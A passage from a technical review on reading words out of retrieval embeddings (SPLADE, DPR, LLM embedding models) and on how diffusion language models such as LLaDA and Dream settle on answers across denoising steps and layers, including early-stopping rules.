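where $z_{ij}$ is the token's logit at position $i$ and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The score of a passage is the dot product of its weights with those of the query, which *Rescaling MLM-Head for Neural Sparse Retrieval* (2026) writes as $s(q,d) = \mathbf{v}_q^{\top}\mathbf{v}_d$. Suppose the highest logit for "bird" is 3 in the query and 1 in the passage. Its weights are then $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and "bird" adds 0.96 to the score, whether or not either text contains the word. Training also penalises the use of many words, so most weights end up at zero.

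With SPLADE, one can calculate exactly how much a word on the list contributes to the search, whereas with DPR one can only suspect that it matters. *SPRINT* (2023) reports that the words SPLADE adds to passages also matter in practice. Without them, a simpler model that adds no words beat SPLADE on six of eight collections. With them, SPLADE improved more than the simpler model did when given words from a separate expansion program.

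But a word can affect the score without having its usual meaning. *Wacky Weights in Learned Sparse Representations* (2021) reports that for the query "androgen receptor define", SPLADE adds sensible words such as "hormone" (weight 179) and "definition" (162), but also gives 70 to "is", 68 to a comma and 56 to "the". In a follow-up, some of the same researchers trained SPLADE models that could use only part of the vocabulary, and these still beat BM25 on MS MARCO. They concluded that SPLADE can store useful information in apparently meaningless words.

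Polyakov, Scells and Eickhoff (2026), in *Understanding Wacky Weights*, looked for such words systematically. They called an added word wacky if it is unimportant in the passages that the search returns, and removed the wackiest words from the queries. Removing up to 1,000 of them did no more harm than removing random ones. When more were removed, the newer SPLADE-v3 lost clearly more accuracy on MS MARCO than with random removals, but SPLADE-v2 did not. On most other collections the wacky words mattered no more than random ones, so the models seem to use them mainly to adapt to their training data. The favoured words also changed with that data, from names such as "edmund" and "mira" in models trained on MS MARCO to Cyrillic, Hebrew and Arabic characters in one trained on Natural Questions.

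Polyakov and colleagues also noticed, in an informal check, that "Pedro" could stand for topics related to Latin America. *The Role of Vocabularies in Learning Sparse Representations for Ranking* (2025) conjectures that training gradually turns the whole vocabulary into a code for ranking. This can happen in SPLADE because its training rewards any use of a word that improves the search. DPR's training never calculates the list, so it has no such effect on the meaning of words. DPR's lists may be more natural because the search doesn't use them directly.

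### Text vectors from large language models

Ram and colleagues' finding doesn't extend to all retrievers of BERT's size. In *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024) saw no similar effect in preliminary experiments with four other families of small text-embedding models (SimCSE, GTE, Contriever and E5). They suggest that small models change more during contrastive training, and that BERT's output layer transforms a vector too much before comparing it with the word embeddings. Their result is compatible with the rotation argument, since nothing in the training forces the vectors to stay readable.

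Larger left-to-right models were more consistent. All eight embedding models that Nie and colleagues studied gave lists related to the text. For "What diseases are parrots prone to?", the list included "disease", "birds" and "suscept", the beginning of "susceptible". Before they were turned into embedding models, the same language models mostly gave words like "and" and "the".

Nie and colleagues traced much of the difference to one direction, the first principal component, along which the original vectors are largest overall. This direction contributed mainly to meaningless words. Shifting the original vectors along it was enough to bring words from the text to the top, so the vectors already contained that information before contrastive training. Nie and colleagues also used the lists for search without further training. Keeping the 1,000 to 3,000 highest-ranked tokens for each document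 preserved over 80% of the original models' search performance. These lists are far longer than a person would read, so the result doesn't show that the top ten words capture most of a text.

#### Removing the common words

*Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* projected the vector for a paragraph about the logit lens, and common words also dominated its lists. Llama's top six tokens were "the", a comma, "a", a quotation mark, "in" and "that". After the study's filter removed the directions that mainly affect common words, the list began with "activations" and included "representations" and "viewpoints". It also included "ambre" and "sole", which have no obvious connection to the paragraph.

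Besides making the vectors easier to read, the filter made them more useful. With half of the directions removed, average scores on MTEB, a broad benchmark for text embeddings, rose by 3.0% to 14.1% in the six main combinations of model and prompting method. In one of these combinations, keeping a random half of the numbers in the vectors lowered the scores, so the gain isn't simply due to shorter vectors. The gain may not come entirely from suppressing common words, though, because the filter also removes everything else in those directions.

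*Text2Token* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained a model so that the projection of its text vector would match the important words of the text. The resulting vectors scored higher on average on MTEB than those of LLM2Vec, a leading model trained contrastively without labelled data. Matching a text's important words is therefore a workable training goal for text vectors, as well as a side effect of contrastive training.

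In one of their examples, a sentence about the noori, a stringed instrument, several models put "No" near the top. It looks like a negation, but it is the first piece of "Noori".

#### The same text with different instructions

Many newer models take an instruction along with the text, and the instruction changes which words come top. Nie and colleagues gave LLM2Vec the sentence "I really enjoyed the movie last night." Without an instruction, the top five words were all about films. With an instruction to classify the emotion, they were "Joy", "joy", "happiness", "joy" and "Love" (the repeats are separate tokens that differ in capitals or spacing). Without the instruction, the sentence was also closer to one about not enjoying the movie (similarity 0.821) than to one about having a great time at a film that afternoon (0.718). With it, the sentence about having a great time was slightly closer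 (0.829 against 0.814).

*Let LLMs Speak Embedding Languages* (2025) found a similar shift in a model that produces its text vector in several steps. For "Why is it so hard to track down this card?", early steps gave words from the sentence, such as "hard" and "card". Later steps gave "seek" and "inquiry" when the instruction was about the intention, and "frustrating" and "struggle" when it was about the emotion.

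A vector can represent a text that hasn't been written yet. In *LLM2Vec-Gen*, BehnamGhader, Adlakha and colleagues (2026) appended ten special tokens to a query and trained them so that their combined vector matches an embedding of the language model's own answer. The language model stays frozen and doesn't have to write the answer during a search. For a harmful request, the vector represents a refusal rather than the request. Finding "nine" in the readout of such a vector for the Supreme Court question would be the intended result of training, whereas in DPR it was a surprise.

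### Is the vocabulary the right dictionary?

A sparse autoencoder can provide labels for a model's vectors that don't come from its vocabulary. It learns a set of features and rebuilds each vector from a small number of them. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (2025) trained one on DPR's passage vectors and had a language model describe each feature from the passages that activate it most. People who saw only the descriptions of a passage's features picked out the right passage 94% of the time. Descriptions can name topics that no single token names, but their wording depends on a second model.

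Clavié, Lee and colleagues (*Latent Terms*, 2026) applied the method to the hidden states at individual positions instead of the single vector for the text. They treated the 32,768 learned features as words and searched with BM25. About a third of the features stood for particular words, and most of the others for broad topics. On BEIR, this raised the score of the retriever Contriever from 41.5% to 47.4%. The same procedure reached only 24.5% with a BERT that had no retrieval training, so most of the useful structure came from that training.

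The difference was much larger on LIMIT, a test that is easy for keyword search and very hard for single vectors. Contriever's own vectors found 2.7% of the relevant documents within the first 20 results, whereas the features found 51%. The hidden states evidently contained a lot of information that comparing single vectors didn't use. The same may be true of the passage about Michael Jack. "Michael" ranks low on the list for the whole passage, but it could still be easy to read at the positions where the name occurs, as visible words usually are in BERT-base. Applying the output layer to DPR's hidden states at those positions would show whether the name is missing there too or only from the passage's vector.

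## Can a diffusion language model's answer be read before it is written?

A diffusion language model predicts its whole answer at every denoising step, but the sampler, the program that builds the text, discards most of these predictions. To study them, a researcher only has to save them. Unlike readouts from earlier layers within one step, the predictions come from the last layer, so the output layer can decode them without a translator.

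### How the text fills in

Suppose the question is how much fiber a robe needs if it takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white. Generation then goes as follows:

1. The sampler puts a fixed number of [MASK] tokens, say 256, after the question.
2. The model runs once on the question and the masks, and returns a probability distribution over the vocabulary at every masked position.
3. The sampler chooses one or more positions, takes a token from each of their distributions and writes it into the text.
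4. It discards the predictions for all other positions, which stay masked.
5. The model runs again on the new text, and the cycle repeats until no masks are left.

In the standard procedure, a token that the sampler has written stays for good, while predictions at masked positions can still change.

The sampler also needs a rule for choosing which positions to fill. It can choose them at random or fill those where the model is most confident. Many samplers combine the second rule with blocks, finishing the first 32 positions before they start on the next 32. An answer near the end of the text is then not written until the last blocks, although the model makes a prediction at its position from the first step.

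### Right answers halfway through

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*, followed these predictions in LLaDA-8B. They used GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. At each step they recorded the top token at every position and noted when these tokens first matched the correct answer. They counted only questions that the model got right in the end. These are the results for GSM8K:

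| Order of writing | Prompt | Answer has appeared after 25% of steps | After 50% of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident first, blocks of 32 | Standard | 7.9% | 24.2% |
| Most confident first, blocks of 32 | With "Answer:" near the end | 59.7% | 75.8% |
| Random, anywhere in the text | Standard | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| Random, anywhere in the text | With "Answer:" near the end | 94.6% | |

On MMLU, up to 99% of the answers had appeared by halfway through decoding. In the robe problem, after about half the steps, the text already ended with "The answer is 3", while masks still covered the calculation that half of 2 is 1.

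The random order also didn't use blocks, so the difference between the two orders has more than one cause. After half the steps, a sampler that works in blocks has filled only the first half of the text, and the answer's neighbours are usually still masked, while a random sampler has filled half of the positions throughout the text, sometimes including the answer itself. But most of the early answers can't be explained by the sampler having already filled them in. In the first quarter of the steps, a random sampler has only a one-in-four chance of filling any given position, so more than 60% of the answers must have been readable while at least part of the answer was still masked.

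The high percentages also exclude the questions that the model got wrong. Random order makes correct answers visible sooner, but in a separate comparison on GSM8K, Li and colleagues measured an accuracy of 63.8% with random order and 71.3% with the most confident tokens first. If the 63.8% accuracy applied here too, 97.2% of the correct answers would be about 62% of all questions.

### Why distant masks fade

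Including "Answer:" in the prompt helps because a diffusion model has to predict where each token goes as well as what it is. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Discreteness in Diffusion LLMs*, looked at what LLaDA predicts before it writes anything. They asked it whether brain cells can move, appended 128 masks, ran the model once and saved the top three tokens at each position.

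The model made confident, suitable predictions at the first few positions, such as "Yes" and "brain". From about the twelfth to the twenty-ninth position, its predictions drifted towards "the" and punctuation. Further out, it gave high probability to the end-of-text marker. The same pattern appeared for 100 other prompts, and Dream behaved similarly.

Jin and colleagues explain this with mutual information. Let $x_i$ be the token at position $i$ and $x_O$ the visible text. The less the visible text reveals about $x_i$, the closer the best possible prediction comes to the token's general frequency:

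$$p(x_i \mid x_O) \to p(x_i) \quad \text{as} \quad I(x_i; x_O) \to 0$$

This differs from an output layer's frequency bias, which adds the same scores whatever the text, because here common words are the right guess. Even a perfect model couldn't name the fortieth word of a reply, since that word depends on how the reply begins, and it can begin in many ways. So finding "the" at the top of the list for a distant mask doesn't show that the model lacks an answer. The model may have worked out that the robe takes 3 bolts without being able to predict where the "3" will appear.

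Fixing the position removes that uncertainty. In one GSM8K problem, the correct answer became the top prediction at step 88 with the "Answer:" prompt, compared with step 119 without it. Li and colleagues point out that the prompt reveals only the answer's position. But it also changes how the model generates text, so the earlier appearance doesn't carry over to replies without such a prompt.

### Does an early answer mean that the model knows it?

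Li and colleagues recorded when the correct answer first appeared. An answer that appeared at step 40, vanished at step 41 and returned at step 200 counted as found at step 40. If the correct answer vanished for good, the question wasn't in the sample.

*Time Is a Feature* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often LLaDA-8B predicts the right answer at an intermediate step but ends with a wrong one. The model answered GSM8K problems in 64 steps, with room for 128 tokens. Its final answer was right for 68.5% of the problems, but the right answer appeared at some step for 80.5%. About 15% of the problems for which the right answer appeared therefore ended with a wrong one. In one problem, the model predicted 25, the correct answer, at step 55 but 2 at step 64.

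The 80.5% has the same weakness as the any-layer count of BERT's facts, here with 64 chances instead of 12. Wang and colleagues tried to pick the right step without an answer key by letting the steps vote, with later steps counting more:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{t} f(t)\,\mathbf{1}[\text{step } t \text{ gives answer } a]$$

where $f(t)$ is the weight of step $t$. This improved accuracy by only 1.5% on average over their benchmarks, little compared with the 12-point gap on GSM8K. Many of the vanished answers were probably passing guesses that no voting rule would favour.

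Instability is still a useful warning that an answer may be wrong. Wang and colleagues grouped the answers from all steps by meaning and computed the entropy of the groups, which is zero if every step gives the same answer. The entropy was generally lower for problems the model finally got right. They also trained the model to keep its answers stable, without telling it which were correct, and this alone raised its score on Countdown, an arithmetic game, by 24.7% on average.

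*Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs* (2026) proposes a stricter measure than the first correct appearance. It looks for the point from which a position's top token matches the final output and no longer changes. In symbols, this is

$$s_i = \min\{t : \hat{x}_i^{u} = \hat{x}_i^{T} \text{ for all } u \geq t\}$$

where $\hat{x}_i^{u}$ is the top token at position $i$ in step $u$, and $T$ is the last step. This requires no answer key and covers wrong answers as well as right ones. It is only available afterwards, however, and since a written token can't change, it shows an early prediction only if $s_i$ comes before the step at which the sampler writes the token.

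Such a measure would also help interpret another of Li and colleagues' findings. When LLaDA's final answer was wrong, it mostly last changed in the final 20% of the steps. They conclude that the model usually has low confidence when it is wrong. But they report when right answers first appear and when wrong answers last change. An answer that flips back and forth first appears early and last changes late, so comparing the two groups requires the same measure for both.

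#### Making the answer wait

If the early prediction were as good as later ones, making the model wait before writing its answer wouldn't improve accuracy. *Answer First, Reason Later* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 640 GSM8K problems converted to multiple-choice questions with four options. The text had 280 masks for the reasoning, then "Final answer:" and a single mask for the letter.

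Without restrictions, LLaDA wrote the letter after about 2% of the process and Dream after less than 1%. The researchers then prevented the sampler from writing the letter before step 140 of 281. As a control, they delayed a word in the reasoning that the sampler would otherwise have written equally early.

| Model | No delay | Reasoning word delayed | Answer delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 86.7% | 87.5% | 90.0% |
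| LLaDA-1.5 | 87.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Dream-7B | 55.3% | 55.8% | 69.7% |

Delaying the answer helped all three models more than delaying another word did. In Dream, the delay corrected 18.0% of all answers and made 3.6% wrong. LLaDA's early answer letters were already right most of the time, but the models answered better once part of the reasoning was written. Yeom and colleagues add that the model has the whole question at every step and may do much of the calculation without writing it down, so an early answer isn't a blind guess.

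The reserved position makes the answer appear early. When the models wrote freely on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, LLaDA wrote its answer after 23% of the process and Dream after 42%. The prompt with "Answer:" in Li and colleagues' experiment may work the same way. It makes the answer readable sooner and possibly causes the sampler to write it too soon.

Even in free writing, the order of the text on the page can differ from the order in which the model wrote it. On MATH-500, with room for 512 tokens, LLaDA wrote the answer before at least half of the reasoning printed above it in 73.9% of its replies. *Thinking Diffusion* (2026) found that in diffusion models that also take images, the final answer appeared before the seventh step in over 30% of cases, and that this happened less when the models had more steps and more room. Asking LLaDA to think step by step on GSM8K raised the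 share of replies that put the answer first from 15.9% to 24.5%. When Yeom and colleagues let the sampler write only within 16 positions of the first remaining mask, accuracy with this instruction rose from 74.3% to 83.2%.

For text in general, the meaning seems to settle before the wording. *Denoising Time Matters* (2026) reports that the predicted text soon comes close to the final text. In a test with 100 prompts, disturbing the early steps changed the meaning considerably, while disturbing later steps mostly changed the choice of words. An early readout may therefore indicate fairly well what a reply will be about, even where the exact tokens are not yet settled.

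### Rules for stopping early

A stopping rule has to decide without the answer key whether the current predictions are good enough, so it is a practical test of how far one can trust them. Li and colleagues' rule, Prophet, uses the gap between the two highest logits at each position of the answer, averaged over the set $A$ of those positions:

$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\left(z_{t,i}^{(1)} - z_{t,i}^{(2)}\right)$$

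Once the average gap is high enough, the sampler fills all remaining masks with their top tokens and stops. On GSM8K, the threshold is 8 in the first third of the steps, 5 in the second and 3.5 in the last. A gap of 8 means that the top token is about 3,000 times as likely as the runner-up, and a gap of 3.5 means that it is about 33 times as likely.

In Li and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, LLaDA with Prophet, a rule for stopping early, scored 77.9% using about 160 of 256 steps, against 77.1% with all steps. Stopping early helped most where the later steps lowered accuracy the most. With blocks of 128 positions instead of 32, Prophet raised LLaDA's accuracy from 33.1% to 52.2%. The rule requires knowing where the answer will appear, so Li and colleagues don't recommend it for open-ended text.

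Mohamed, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fast-Decoding Diffusion Language Models via Progress-Aware Confidence Schedules*, tested Prophet on longer texts with the instruction-tuned version of Dream. On news summaries, Prophet ran 31 times as fast as normal decoding, but the quality score fell from 24.4 to 2.8. They attribute this to the small region that Prophet checks, where a brief rise in confidence can stop decoding while the rest of the text is still unsettled. Their own rule, SchED, averages the gap over the whole reply and lowers the threshold smoothly. It made the same model almost four times as fast across ten benchmarks, with practically no loss in quality. The version of Dream without instruction tuning sped up by only 4% to 14% with comparable settings, because its predictions stayed uncertain for longer.

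*Just on Time* (Kohut, Shykula et al., 2026) introduces JoT, a rule that decides separately for each position when to write a token. It writes the token once its probability is a certain multiple of the runner-up's. That multiple is at most 90 for Dream and 30 for LLaDA, and it is lower next to visible tokens, where the context is richer. The table compares the three rules; HumanEval is a test of writing short programs.

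| Rule | Tested by | Model and test | Score with all steps | Score with early stopping | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | Li and colleagues | LLaDA, GSM8K | 77.1 | 77.9 | 1.6× |
| Prophet | Kohut and colleagues | LLaDA, GSM8K | 74.5 | 64.4 | 2.7× |
| Prophet | Li and colleagues | Dream, GSM8K | 75.3 | 75.2 | 1.7× |
| Prophet | Kohut and colleagues | Dream, GSM8K | 81.1 | 68.6 | 2.8× |
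| SchED | Mohamed and colleagues | Dream, ten benchmarks | 58.2 | 58.2 | 3.8× |
| JoT | Kohut and colleagues | LLaDA, GSM8K | 74.5 | 73.4 | 3.8× |
| JoT | Kohut and colleagues | Dream, GSM8K | 81.1 | 78.8 | 5.5× |
| JoT | Kohut and colleagues | Dream, HumanEval | 59.1 | 58.5 | 19.6× |

Prophet's losses in the second test are at least partly due to its settings. Kohut and colleagues used thresholds of 7.5, 5 and 2.5 on GSM8K, lower than those Li and colleagues used, and the rule stopped decoding much sooner. Much of the large speedup on HumanEval probably comes from empty space, since the programs are short, the output has room for 512 tokens, and end markers are easy to predict.

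#### How often would a confident prediction change?

Kohut and colleagues also calculated how often a token that passes their test would have changed if the sampler had waited. Assume that the model's probabilities are correct given the text so far, and that the right token is one of the top two. Let $q$ be the runner-up's share of the probability that the two have between them. As more text appears, $q$ can rise or fall, but its expected future value equals its present one, like a gambler's money in a fair game. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that $q$ ever reaches one half to $2q$. If the top token is at least $\tau$ times as likely as the runner-up, $q$ is at most $1/(1+\tau)$, so

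$$P(\text{the runner-up ever catches up}) \leq \frac{2}{1+\tau}$$

For $\tau = 90$ this is 2.2%, or at most 5.6 positions in a text of 256.

The weak point is the assumption that the probabilities are correct. A higher threshold doesn't help when the model is confident and wrong. In one recipe problem that called for dividing by 2, Dream with JoT committed early to multiplying by 2, and the rest of its reasoning followed from that. In another problem, about 110 coins with 30 more gold than silver, it answered 40, the number of silver coins, when the question asked for the number of gold coins. Dream also made both kinds of mistake without early stopping.

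Confidence was still informative. When Kohut and colleagues sorted 500 problems by how much time JoT saved, the error rate was 7% in the fifth with the most time saved and 30% in the fifth with the least. Predictions that reach high confidence early are thus usually right, largely because the problems are easy.

### Two gaps, two separate predictions

So far, the answer has mostly been a single token. With longer answers, another difficulty arises, because the model gives a separate distribution for each position and no probabilities for combinations. Suppose it considers "New York" and "San Diego" equally likely for two neighbouring gaps. It gives "New" and "San" 0.5 each at the first gap, and "York" and "Diego" 0.5 each at the second. If the sampler draws both tokens in the same step, the results are:

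| | York | Diego |
|---|---|---|
| **New** | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **San** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When the model fills both gaps in one step, it writes "New Diego" or "San York" half the time, although each separate prediction is exactly right. *ParallelBench* (2025) gives the example of "New City", a mixture of "New York" and "Mexico City", and shows that even an ideal model can't avoid this problem when it fills dependent gaps in one step. The problem grows with the number of gaps. Jin and colleagues imagine a model trained on two sentences, "He likes apple" and "I play tennis". Drawing the three words separately gives one of these sentences only a quarter of the time. For the question about brain cells, LLaDA gave "brain" noticeable probability at two nearby positions, so a sampler could write "brain brain".

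Writing one token at a time solves this. Once "New" is in the text, the next pass gives "York" a probability of 1. *Walk fast but be careful* (2026) notes that drawing tokens one at a time, in any order, produces the correct distribution of whole texts if each prediction is correct. Li and colleagues found that LLaDA's score on GSM8K fell as it wrote more tokens per step. With 256 positions to fill, it scored 77.1% at one token per step, 76.2% at two, 58.8% at four and 7.7% at sixteen. Some of the loss may come from the model making fewer passes and so doing less computation.

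The problem affects anyone reading the discarded predictions, even if the sampler writes only one token at a time. Suppose the model gives "New York" 40%, "San Diego" 35% and "San Jose" 25%. "San" leads at the first gap with 60%, and "York" leads at the second with 40%. Together, the top tokens spell "San York", to which the model gives no probability. A row of top tokens is therefore not a draft in the ordinary sense, whether the answer is a name or a number of several tokens.

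Filling in several tokens at once is safer when the model is confident about each one. If the top token at each of two masked positions has a probability of 99%, the pair has a probability of at least 98%, because each token has only a 1% chance of being wrong. But Prophet averages the gap between the top two logits across positions, which can hide an uncertain position. If the gaps at two positions are 9 and 1, their average is 5, which meets Prophet's threshold in the second third of the process, even though the top token at the second position is less than three times as likely as its runner-up.

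### What the undecoded positions contribute

The sampler discards most predictions, but He and colleagues showed with Sudoku and Zebra puzzles that the positions those predictions come from still take part in the calculation. They call these positions latent tokens, and built a model that let them change how many latent tokens the next token could draw on, without retraining. Using more latent tokens gave better results in most settings. On ordinary text, a similar model's perplexity fell from about 48 to 40 as the number of latent tokens grew, compared with 36.5 for a standard diffusion model.

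These positions might help simply by giving the model more room to compute. To test this, He and colleagues added masked future positions to the input of models that write from left to right. They trained the models to predict those tokens too, although the models still wrote only the next one. Accuracy rose from 5.5% to 53.6% on Sudoku puzzles and from 54.7% to 68.8% on Zebra puzzles. On larger Sudoku boards, with 36 rows and columns, adding more of these positions improved the results. When the model wasn't trained to predict the tokens at these positions, adding more of them made the results worse.

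The benefit therefore depends on training each position to predict its own token. This makes sense in a Sudoku, because the digit in one cell depends on what could go in the others. But a cell gets this information by attending to the hidden states at the other positions, and a list of top tokens shows only part of what those states contain. If the readouts for two cells in a row are both split between 3 and 7, neither digit is settled, but together the two cells may already rule out 3 and 7 for the rest of the row.

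## At which layer does a diffusion language model settle on a word?

The predictions that samplers discard come from the last layer. Reading the other layers too at every denoising step gives a grid of predictions by layer and step. A word can appear in this grid many steps before the sampler writes it, but only in layers near the top of the network.

### A grid of layers and steps

Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah filled in such a grid for four models in *Steering Without Breaking*. They let each model generate text, saved hidden states at every step, and multiplied them by the unembedding matrix $W_U$. The agreement for layer $l$ and step $t$ is the share of the $N$ positions where the top token matches the finished text:

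$$A_{l,t} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_v\,(W_U h_{i,t}^{l})_v = x_i^{\mathrm{final}}\right]$$

For MDLM and SEDD, two small models with 12 layers each, they also made a second version with the full output layer. In this version, MDLM's agreement rose gradually in both directions:

| MDLM layer | First step | Halfway | Last of 128 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 11.3% | 20.9% |
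| 6 | 3.8% | 37.9% | 54.9% |
| 9 | 3.8% | 53.3% | 77.4% |
| 12 | 3.6% | 60.1% | 86.9% |

SEDD behaved similarly. In the two large models, agreement stayed low through most of the network and then jumped, around layer 22 of 28 in Dream and layer 26 of 32 in LLaDA. These layer numbers may be off by one, because the researchers read Dream at only 15 depths and LLaDA at only 17, apparently every second layer.

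Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah attribute the contrast to model size, but the models were also tested differently. The small ones wrote text without a prompt, and the table's MDLM readouts used the model's full output layer, whereas those for Dream and LLaDA used only the unembedding matrix.

To read Dream's prediction for a mask, one has to project the hidden state at the position before it. Dream started as Qwen2.5, a left-to-right model, and still uses the vector at each position to predict the next token.

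### Visible words inflate the score

The agreement score covers every position, including those where the sampler has already written the token, so visible tokens can hide poor results at masked positions, as in BERT. LLaDA's highest agreement was 100%, which mainly shows that its output layer reproduces tokens the model can see. LLaDA ran for 64 steps, and if each step fills equally many positions, only 1.6% of them are still masked at the last step. A readout that copied every visible token and got every masked one wrong would score 98.4% at that step. And if the sampler writes the model's top token, the last layer can't be wrong at the remaining masks, because its top tokens there go into the finished text.

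The study also reports that, for MDLM, the last layer's agreement at masked positions rose from 3.6% at the first step to 53.1% at the last. If the steps are equal, as assumed above, fewer than 1% of positions are still masked at the last step. Nearly all of the overall 86.9% agreement therefore comes from visible tokens, which the readout must have reproduced about 87% of the time. If it also reproduced 87% of visible tokens halfway through, when half the positions were masked, the overall 60.1% agreement at that point implies that about a third of the masked positions already showed the right token.

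These figures conflict with the agreement of more than 80% that the study reports for visible tokens from MDLM's sixth layer on. Overall agreement in that layer was 54.9% at the last step, so visible tokens could exceed 80% only if at least 31% of positions were masked. But the last layer's overall agreement was 86.9%, with 53.1% at masked positions, which means at most 28% of positions were masked. So the 80% figure can't apply to the last step and probably comes from an earlier one.

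Agreement at visible positions changes over a run. In Dream it peaked at 97.6% halfway through and fell to 66.4% by the last step, so the model's highest overall agreement, 93%, must also come from an earlier step. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah suggest that agreement fell because nearly finished texts are unlike those Dream was trained on. Dream's shifted output may also contribute. Its output layer reads the position before a token, so attention has to bring the token's information there, whereas in LLaDA the running sum can carry a visible token from the input straight up to where the output layer reads it.

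Only the scores at masked positions concern prediction. Their rise during a run is plausible, because more visible text narrows down what is missing. *Rate-Resolved Text Evaluation with Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) supports this with a different method. Classifiers trained on LLaDA's hidden states at masked positions identified the missing token's type much better when 10% of the text was masked than when 90% was.

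Even at masked positions, the highest possible score may be well below 100%. Suppose the last layer gives its top token a probability of 50% and the sampler draws from that distribution. The top token will then end up in the text only half the time, even if all the upper layers agree on it. So MDLM's 53.1% may be close to the most that any layer could reach.

### Telling the output layer how much is masked

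The reason that MDLM reached at most 8% agreement with the unembedding matrix alone lies in the normalisation that this readout skips. BERT normalises with fixed factors and a fixed bias, but MDLM calculates both from the noise level $\sigma$:

$$z = W_U\big(\gamma(\sigma)\odot \mathrm{LN}(h) + \beta(\sigma)\big)$$

where LN now stands only for subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. The same vector can therefore stand for different words at different steps. Take the three-word vocabulary from the earlier worked example, with embeddings (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 1) for "London" and (0, 2) for "the", and suppose the normalised vector is (1, 1.2) and $\beta$ is zero:

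| Readout | Factors | Vector | Paris | London | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix alone | none | (1, 1.2) | 2 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Text mostly masked | (0.5, 1) | (0.5, 1.2) | 1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Text mostly visible | (1.5, 0.5) | (1.5, 0.6) | 3 | 2.1 | 1.2 |

The output layer predicts a common word when most of the text is masked and "Paris" when most of it is visible. The matrix alone predicts "the" in both cases.

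Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah conclude that MDLM's hidden states are essentially unreadable without the noise level. Their comparison doesn't quite show this, because the matrix alone omits the normalisation as well as the noise level. SEDD has the same architecture and its output layer also receives the noise level, yet the matrix alone reached 72% agreement, compared with 86% for the full output layer. So the matrix alone doesn't necessarily fail when a model's output layer uses the noise level. Applying MDLM's full output layer with a deliberately wrong noise level would show how much the noise level matters. This test would be best scored at masked positions, since the 8% and the 87% both include visible tokens.

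### LLaDA with its full output layer

Zhong, Fang and colleagues examined LLaDA more closely in *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They ran the instruction-tuned version on ten GSM8K problems, with 128 positions per answer, 64 steps and blocks of 32. They applied the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the embedding and all 32 layers, and compared the top tokens with the finished text. They counted only positions in the current and earlier blocks, which leaves out the distant masks that are hardest to predict.

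Before choosing the top token, they suppressed the score of [MASK]. [MASK] is in the vocabulary, so the output layer gives it a logit, but it is never a correct answer. The training formula in *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the loss covers only masked positions, where the target is always the original token. Training can thus teach the model to give [MASK] a low score at the last layer, but it doesn't directly control the scores the output layer computes from a hidden state at layer 5, which may still resemble the input.

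Suppose the readout at such a layer gives [MASK] 90%, "garage" 6% and all other tokens 4% together. Because a finished text contains no [MASK], this would count as an error even if "garage" is right. Excluding [MASK] scales up the probabilities of all other tokens and puts "garage" first with 60%. The exclusion can therefore raise the measured accuracy but never lower it. The agreement formula in *Steering Without Breaking* doesn't exclude [MASK], so some of the low agreement in early layers may come from [MASK] ranking first.

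#### Small changes and a sudden switch

Zhong and colleagues found that hidden states change gradually from layer to layer, with an average cosine similarity of 0.930 between neighbouring layers. The largest change was from the embedding to the first layer. The last layer's vectors changed even less from one denoising step to the next, with similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99.

A cosine of 0.93 is an angle of about 22 degrees, so four changes of this size in the same direction add up to almost a right angle. A gradual change can also switch the top token abruptly, so agreement can jump even when the hidden states change smoothly. In the three-word vocabulary, suppose a vector moves through four layers in equal steps, from (0.4, 1) through (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) to (1, 0.4). Neighbouring vectors all have a cosine of at least 0.96, but the top word is "the" in the first two layers and "Paris"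 in the last two.

Readout accuracy rose most clearly in the final layers. From one late layer to the next, the number of wrong tokens that became right grew more than the number of right tokens that became wrong. Zhong and colleagues also plotted masked and visible positions separately. Accuracy rose with depth at both and was higher at visible positions. The gain at masked positions is the important result because the late layers can't achieve it by copying.

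The sample is small. The ten answers contain 1,280 positions, but positions in the same answer are not independent, so the general shape of the curves is more trustworthy than small differences between layers. The success rate for whole answers is even less certain, because LLaDA solved seven of only ten problems, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 93%.

Zhong and colleagues also removed groups of four layers and counted the problems LLaDA still solved. It solved none without layers 1 to 4, three without layers 15 to 18 and one without layers 29 to 32. The early layers are evidently necessary even though their readouts predict almost nothing.

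Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) seem to have found the opposite in *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*. When they skipped six of LLaDA's layers, chosen because their output closely resembled their input, the model kept 94% of its GSM8K score. Qwen2.5 kept 42% with only four layers skipped. The two results for LLaDA can both be right, because Goel and colleagues never skipped two layers in a row, so each gap was small enough that the next layer could still process its input.

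### Is the word missing before layer 26?

The late jump in LLaDA could mean that the word reaches the masked position late, or that it is there earlier in a form the output layer can't decode. As with BERT, visible positions help distinguish these explanations, because the word is already in the input. LLaDA's accuracy at visible positions was also lower in early layers than in late ones, so at least part of the rise there must come from the format of the hidden states. The low early scores at masked positions may have the same cause.

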